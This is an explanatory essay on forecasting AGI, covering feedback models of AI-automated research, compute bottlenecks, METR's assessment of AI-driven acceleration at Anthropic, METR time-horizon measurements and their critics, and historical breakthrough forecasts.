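If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 19% less time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.7 and the third 7.9. The times for all the doublings add up to about 64 months, by which point A would be infinite. That can't happen, so some limit the model leaves out has to take over first, but progress could become extremely fast before it did.

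If β is 1.1 instead, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Software still improves, with AI doing all the research, but the acceleration fades. If the two exponents are equal, growth continues at a steady rate.

Whether AI research runs away in this sense therefore depends on two exponents that nobody has measured well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a ratio roughly equivalent to λ/β, for which the threshold is 1. Their central guess was 1.2, but they thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible, so progress could either run away or die out. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented a paper that models the same loop, and it also left open whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

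Partial automation weakens the feedback loop. While people still do an essential part of the research, doubling the number of AI researchers does not double R, so λ has to exceed β by a wider margin. AI could greatly speed up a company's research for years without the acceleration ever becoming self-sustaining.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and copying a model doesn't create more chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing power for experiments rather than for the final training of models it released.

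Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week and its staff can prepare 50. If AI lets them prepare 1,000, the company runs 100 and the other 900 wait. The speed-up is 2, not 20. A less rigid version treats research effort as a product:

R = L^a · C^(1 − a)

Here L is the labour of people and AI, C is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, ten times as much labour with the same chips gives only 3.2 times the effort. In the feedback model, with L rising in proportion to A and C fixed, the growth rate becomes A^(aλ − β). With the earlier values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent changes from +0.3 to −0.1, so each doubling of A takes 7% longer than the last instead of 19% less time. Growth therefore slows gradually when computing power is fixed, even though λ is still greater than β.

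The main reply is that better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level. In the equation, C then rises with A, and the loop is as strong as before. But this only helps if experiments on models of a fixed level remain informative. The value of some ideas, such as the transformer, becomes clear only at scale. If experiments have to grow along with the leading models, more efficient training doesn't allow more of them.

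Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour appeared to replace computing power fairly easily when they treated all computing power for research alike. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, more of one appeared to be of little use without more of the other. Data on four companies over ten years can't show which version is right, and almost all of that period came before AI could do much research.

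### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides better evidence about a real company. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let them see benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on computing power, algorithmic efficiency, code volume and spending on agents. They also did about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to models and tokens to use them.

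METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. Members of the team still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence.

The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated the trend at about 13.6 points a year, so the new rate would be about 26 points a year.

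This estimate depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic had measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above the old trend, which is about five months of progress at once. A jump like that raises the average for a year but need not happen again. The unreleased models are evidence against this reading because they continue the steeper line. Without them, Anthropic's estimate in its Haiku 5.5 documentation was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

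### What caused the acceleration

METR says it is confident that the most mundane explanation, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. Anthropic used more computing power every year, but the rate of growth had not increased.

The acceleration could have other causes. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started it but don't account for how long it has lasted. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The earlier speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models is a precedent, because a new training method can make progress faster without AI having done any of the research.

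METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would still have been progressing at 1.2 times its old rate.

Outsiders can't check that 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says it cut the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed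 with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks.

The redactions are a serious weakness, but they don't obviously favour a high or a low figure. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to appear to be making rapid progress. But it had also said publicly in August that its models had not reached the level of acceleration at which its own policy requires stronger precautions, so a high figure was awkward.

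That policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from her reading of the report that Anthropic has crossed the main threshold too (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

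The finding is weaker evidence about AGI than about Anthropic's speed. METR says one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration is that the AECI consists largely of tasks that software can check. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes lagged behind the models' practical effects. The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are getting better at messy tasks twice as fast as before.

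### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and people's estimates of their own speed have misled researchers before. In a METR experiment from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, and METR's later data pointed towards a real speedup. But nobody has shown that people have become better at estimating it.

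Even an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with a twofold rate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the whole would go twice as fast. The rate could also double if all labour became 12 times as productive but experiments still needed the same chips. In the formula for research effort, 12^a equals 2 when *a* is 0.28, which would mean that labour matters less than chips. The polls and the AECI figure also cover different periods. The polls describe October 2026, while the AECI figure averages a whole year, and faster work in October can only improve a model that the company trains later.

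People also take on less valuable work when AI makes it quicker to do. A researcher who used to make one graph may now make twelve, but the first is still the most useful. In a METR (2026) survey of workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

Another estimate comes from the amount of code. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in a note that eightfold growth in merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. A common economic formula shows how this could work. If a researcher's output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1 − s), and *s* is one third, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa (2026) assumes each line is as good and concise as before. If half of the new code were padding, the formula would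 give 1.6 times the output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

These methods give different results for individual researchers, but they are consistent with the company's progress roughly doubling, and none makes a twelvefold increase plausible.

### Does a doubling feed itself?

In the feedback model, a growth rate could double because AI tools raised research effort to a new level, in which case harder problems would gradually slow progress again. It could also double because each generation speeds up the next by more than the problems get harder. Telling these apart requires tracking the growth rate over several generations, since one year of faster growth fits both. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after the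 report.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or computing power for experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The doubling is evidence against the strictest version of the argument about chips, in which labour can never substitute for computing power. If that were true, progress could not have accelerated so much while training compute grew at its old pace, unless Anthropic had moved many more chips to experiments or got more out of each one. But chips could still become a bottleneck at more than twice the old speed. For example, a company that can prepare 50 experiments and has enough chips to run 100 won't be limited by chips until it can prepare more than 100.

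Developers can also slow the loop on purpose. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that present AI can't build its own successor without people, but might be able to in the near future. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier away from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants American law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished its three internal models a month or two apart, so the longer wait could mean that each model helps build the one two generations later instead of the next one.

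### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. It matters more as chips become the scarce resource. Suppose a company can test 100 ideas a month. If one in ten of its researchers' ideas works, it gets 10 successes. If an AI produces 10,000 ideas and one in a hundred works, 100 of them are good, but a random selection of 100 would contain only about one. More ideas don't help unless the AI can also tell which are promising. In mathematics, Lean can check a candidate proof with little compute, but testing an idea in AI research requires an experiment, which uses the scarce chips.

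Chenglei Si and colleagues tested a language model's research taste. In 2024, experts rated its research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. A year later, 43 researchers were each assigned an idea, from either the model or a human, and spent over 100 hours carrying it out. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than those for the human ideas, and on several measures the human ideas now scored higher. The model had been good at writing ideas that sounded promising, which is a reason not to judge a model's taste by its proposals alone. Because the model dates from 2024, the result doesn't measure the taste of current systems.

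Taste may also be partly learnable. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 past comparisons and let it search for related papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time on a test set of later papers. On a smaller set about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, no better than guessing. Leading models without this training also did no better than chance. Large AI companies could train on their private records of many more experiments, including unpublished failures.

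Research taste includes judging whether a benchmark measures the right thing, as well as predicting the winner of a comparison on it. The abilities that critics say are missing have no agreed benchmark. To test learning on the job, a company would have to follow a model through months of real work to see whether it improved as a person would, then repeat the trial for each competing idea. AI can write the code for such a trial in an afternoon, but the trial would still take months unless someone found a shorter test that predicts the result, and finding one would itself take good research taste.

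## Forecasting by extending measured trends

Nobody can date an idea that researchers haven't had yet, but forecasters can measure how fast AI models have been improving and extend the line. A forecast of AGI that starts from computing power, as Aschenbrenner's did, depends on four links:

1. More computing power lowers a model's loss.
2. Lower loss brings higher benchmark scores.
3. Higher benchmark scores mean that the model can do more real work.
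4. A system that can do enough real work is AGI, or soon leads to it.

The evidence is weaker for each successive link. It is good for the first, since OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, although forecasts of the computing power needed to reach a given loss can be wrong by a factor of 100. For the second link, researchers can predict average scores fairly well but often can't predict particular skills. Forecasters had very little data on the third link before 2026, and they still have almost none on the fourth.

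### Do skills appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some skills seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and so it could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then accuracy jumped. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing at 10^22 operations and far better at a few times 10^23. If the skills that AGI requires appear this way, extending a smooth loss curve will not predict them.

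Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rules create most of the jumps. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and only a completely correct answer counts. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its score is p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Completely correct answers |
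|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same 15 points each time, but the score stays near zero for most of the way, then jumps from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they instead measured how far GPT-3's answers to sums were from the right digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

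A payroll department needs the whole sum to be right, so for its purposes the jump from 11% to 60% is real. But someone who had measured accuracy per step in smaller models could have predicted it.

Partial credit doesn't smooth out every jump in scores. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, which is good evidence for the second link. But on MMLU, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. A forecaster can find such a threshold only after some model has crossed it.

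### Predicting a score in advance

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve a subset of the HumanEval programming problems. OpenAI took models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power and extended the trend in the average logarithm of their success rates, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta first predicted the probability the model would assign to the correct answers to a set of school science questions, then used earlier models to convert that probability into a score. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase in computing power and was only slightly too low.

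In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in the models' scores. Using only weaker models, they could predict roughly how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

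These successes may not be typical. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published scaling results in 2025 and found that a simple scaling law fitted well on only 39% of the tasks. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The test asked whether a bet that had turned out badly had been worth taking, given the odds.

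A model's score on a multiple-choice test can fall even as its loss improves. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 20% and the most tempting wrong answer 15%, and so answer correctly. A larger model might give them 30% and 35%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Such reversals partly cancel out over many questions, which makes averages easier to forecast than single skills. This helps little if AGI depends on one particular skill, such as research taste.

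All of these methods also start from pretraining. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training, so a forecast based on loss would have missed it. Many forecasters now skip the first two links and plot benchmark results directly against the date.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are too short-lived to be used for forecasting by extending trends. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4. Since 2024 all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the test can no longer distinguish between them.

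METR's time horizon replaces the percentage with a length of time, which has no upper limit. foxphilip describes the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR pays people with the right expertise to do each task and records how long they take. It then has the AI agent attempt the same tasks, estimates how the agent's chance of success varies with the time people took, and reads the horizon off the resulting curve.

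METR's curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- h is the 50% time horizon.
- b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If the 50% horizon h is two hours and the slope b is 1, the agent succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter (smaller b).

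The time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether models can complete it. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of early 2025 completed almost every task that took people under four minutes and fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. The logarithm of each leading model's horizon rises in a nearly straight line when plotted against release date, so the horizon doubles at roughly regular intervals. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, a factor of about 5,400.

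A model with a two-hour horizon may be unable to do some two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in that time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

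In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. He objects in particular to the times recorded for humans, which come from about three people per task. METR found these people largely through its staff's contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. It also paid bonuses for speed, which should at least partly offset that. More importantly, if everyone took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The bias would distort the trend only if it were stronger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible, but Witkin doesn't show that it is.

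His other two objections are harder to answer. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's original suite have published solutions, which newer models may have memorised. And no model in METR's first study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models improved at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness seems to have lowered their success rates without slowing their improvement. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, which makes them tidier than most office work.

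### How far the line reaches

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks and estimated how long the 50% horizon takes to double. The doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecast changes greatly depending on which of these doubling times it uses.

In May 2026, METR gave 16 hours as the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. From that starting point, a working month of about 167 hours is log₂(167/16) = 3.38 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.97 doublings away.

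| Doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 301 days (March 2027) | 620 days (January 2028) |
| 131 days | 443 days (July 2027) | 912 days (November 2028) |
| 196.5 days | 665 days (March 2028) | 1,369 days (February 2030) |

The shortest doubling time is estimated from the most relevant models, but also from the smallest number of models, and such estimates have been unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR used new tasks and a few more models and estimated 89 days for the two years combined.

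The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours. The suite had few harder tasks to show where the model would begin to fail. METR's David Rein said on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy". His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Going from 5 to 66 hours takes 3.7 doublings, more than going from 16 hours to a working month.

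Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do one.

METR extended the suite anyway, adding some tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from the wider set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

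That is a doubling time of about 110 days, between the two fastest rates in the table. At that rate, and assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon would reach a working month in about 7 months (mid-2027) and a working year in about 20 (mid-2028). These dates are for 50% success. METR found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which would add 7 to 9 months at the same doubling rate.

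The new figures solve one problem but introduce another, because METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks, whereas it had measured most of the shorter ones. If its estimates are twice the true times, a horizon that depends mainly on those tasks will also be about twice as long as it should be. That error would change a forecast by only one doubling, which is less than the old interval for Opus 4.6, so the update probably makes the trend line more trustworthy overall.

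### Whether progress has sped up

The choice between 89 and 196.5 days depends on whether progress really accelerated or a few recent models happened to do well. Epoch AI examined this in April 2026 using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. This is a better test than choosing the curve that best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

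Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the second starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

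The acceleration is real, but Epoch AI warns that it may be confined to mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon 40% faster in October 2024.

Long forecasts depend on the shape of the curve, which the analysis can't identify. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the pair of straight lines. If a horizon doubles every four months, seven more doublings take 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the last, seven take 21 months, and an infinite number takes only 40 months. After two doublings, the two forecasts differ by less than two weeks, a gap too small to notice when one model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of ten.

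One could equally argue that the fast period will end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training costs and companies could no longer multiply it cheaply. METR's 3.6-month doubling time is evidence that growth hadn't slowed by November. But one commenter had noticed that after o3 the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its older, slower trend, while the 50% horizon kept climbing. METR staff thought noise had probably raised some of the recent 50% estimates.

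OpenAI's own data show at most a small acceleration. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the best models since late 2024. Anthropic's index implies about 26 points a year over a similar period. This gap may reflect a difference between the companies' progress or between their indexes, since each company chooses which tests and unreleased models to include.

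### What agents do in real jobs

METR's November update also tested the third link, from benchmarks to work. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models could do a week of programming, so a single horizon can't describe both kinds of work.

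Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported agents' success rates on tasks that the company's researchers gave them at work. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

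In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these figures to criticise the whole practice of extending benchmark trends. He converts the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into METR time horizons and compares them with the companies' internal results. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The scenario *AI 2027*, which forecast superhuman AI within a few years, implied horizons 111 and 114 times the internal ones. For the best model from any company on 1 September, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

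OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The two groups of tasks have typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, using the midpoint of each group's range on a logarithmic scale. METR's curve can be drawn through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two- to four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four- to eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
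| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close enough to Naam's 12 minutes to support his figure, although it is far below two hours, where these data begin. The Google ratio depends on his reading of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The table also shows that at 50% success, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6, which a comparison at 80% hides. So the agents improved at nearly the rate that the benchmark suggests, but from a much lower level, and they hardly became more reliable on short tasks. OpenAI warned that changes in the tasks may have distorted these results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The success rate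 would rise if researchers learned what agents do well, and fall if they began to hand over harder work.

Naam's essay ends with three objections from readers. The first concerns his use of the ECI, which was never meant to measure task length. If the ECI rises by 14 points in the time that METR's horizon doubles three times, one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. Epoch AI's 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro was nearly 7 points wide, so converting that score gives a horizon that is uncertain by almost a factor of three, far less than the 33-fold gap. METR's new results produce a similar gap without the ECI. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times Naam's 12 minutes. His 26.7 hours for the best model looks too high by this measure.

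Another objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead that data from OpenAI and Google are out of date. This could affect the ratio of 133, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with a forecast for those same models. Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months at the current rate for its agents to have closed even the 33-fold gap, which is five doublings. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't show a lead of that size. Naam complains, fairly, that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

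The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR uses tasks that people have completed or that it believes they could complete. A researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system the agent can't reach, or to reproduce a result that was a mistake. If a quarter of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed at 80% of them. Removing that quarter from OpenAI's October figures raises the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 58 and reduces the 33-fold gap to about ninefold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share of impossible tasks, and a quarter is probably too high.

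METR's times also come from people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to its own researchers. When METR compared outside contractors with its own staff on a handful of problems in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might therefore take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.5 hours. Together with some impossible tasks, this difference could explain the entire gap even if both sets of measurements are correct.

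Naam is right about how people read the chart, but he goes too far in calling the chart itself wrong. An employer's staff do know their projects, so a company that wants to replace two hours of their work needs a model with a METR horizon of perhaps 10 to 36 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference adds 8 to 15 months to a forecast. If reliability keeps improving this slowly, the delay could be far longer, because the agents in OpenAI's data would still need checking after almost every task.

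### From work to AGI

No measurement establishes what level of performance at work would amount to AGI. METR's tasks cover only a small part of the work that counts towards AGI under OpenAI's charter. If time horizons in other fields range over several orders of magnitude, AI systems could reach a horizon of a working year in software while still at an hour in some occupations. Even a horizon of a working year in every field might not satisfy Chollet's definition of AGI, which depends on how efficiently a system learns.

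It is also unclear how long a horizon AGI would require. A year's work often consists of week-long tasks that a manager divides up and checks, so a well-managed system with a one-week horizon could do much of it. Other jobs depend on what someone has learned over the year and can't be divided among a series of newcomers. Two forecasters can agree about every point on METR's chart and still disagree about the date by almost seven doublings, or two years at the current rate, if one requires a horizon of one month and the other requires ten years.

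Many forecasters avoid the problem by looking for the point at which AI speeds up AI research, after which they expect the trend to steepen. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that this would take a horizon of about six months (roughly 1,000 working hours), which would probably double the speed of research inside AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic had reached about that speed in October 2026, mostly because of AI, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. If both figures are roughly right, the guess was too high by a factor of 25. Naam's comparison suggests that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do at work, but here much shorter horizons than expected seem to have had the predicted effect.

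## Why breakthroughs are hard to date, and how past forecasts fared

Forecasters can use a trend line to predict when AGI will arrive only if the methods behind the trend are enough to reach it. If AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, they have to predict a discovery. Long before language models existed, philosophers doubted that anyone could do this.

### Predicting an idea before anyone has it

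In a classic argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends partly on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes and a hub. He has now invented the wheel himself, so nobody else can invent it later.

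The same applies to AI research. Anyone who could describe exactly how a model should keep learning after release would already have most of the method, and without that description nobody has much basis for estimating how long the work will take.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but people sometimes predict a result without knowing how anyone will reach it. For decades, chip makers planned on density doubling about every two years, although in 1980 nobody knew most of the techniques they would be using in 2000. This worked because many small inventions together produced a steady average rate of improvement, and there is no such average to rely on when progress depends on one large missing idea.

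### Whether breakthroughs give warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that even the people about to make a discovery often don't know that it is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but he ran the first one in 1942.

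Leo Szilard, who worked with Fermi, was much more hopeful. He had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, soon after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". But Szilard still couldn't predict when a chain reaction would be achieved. He needed an element that would release more neutrons than it absorbed, and he spent years investigating the wrong ones. Uranium became the obvious candidate only after other scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938.

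Yudkowsky took his title from an experiment in which students sat in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 38% of groups of three did. He concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react. He expected no similar event to make experts agree that AGI was near.

The Wrights' and Fermi's forecasts are remembered because they were wrong. People rarely retell correct forecasts that something was 50 years away, so such examples can't show how often breakthroughs arrive without warning. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attempted a fairer count. It examined nearly 40 historical trends, such as the length of bridges and the power of explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and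 one invention raised it by 250, the jump equalled 125 years of progress.

They found only ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of progress. The most extreme was nuclear weapons, which equalled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. Penicillin, which most people would call a breakthrough, didn't produce even a ten-year jump in the trend for American deaths from syphilis. The researchers had chosen many of the trends because someone suspected a jump in them, so large jumps are probably even rarer among technologies in general.

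This is a good reason to expect some warning before AGI, but only for forecasters watching the right measure. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose with each of a series of models and still surprised nearly everyone who had made a forecast. Progress can also be smooth but too fast for people to react to. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that breakthroughs happen suddenly than against the claim that experts fail to predict them.

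### A model of the wait

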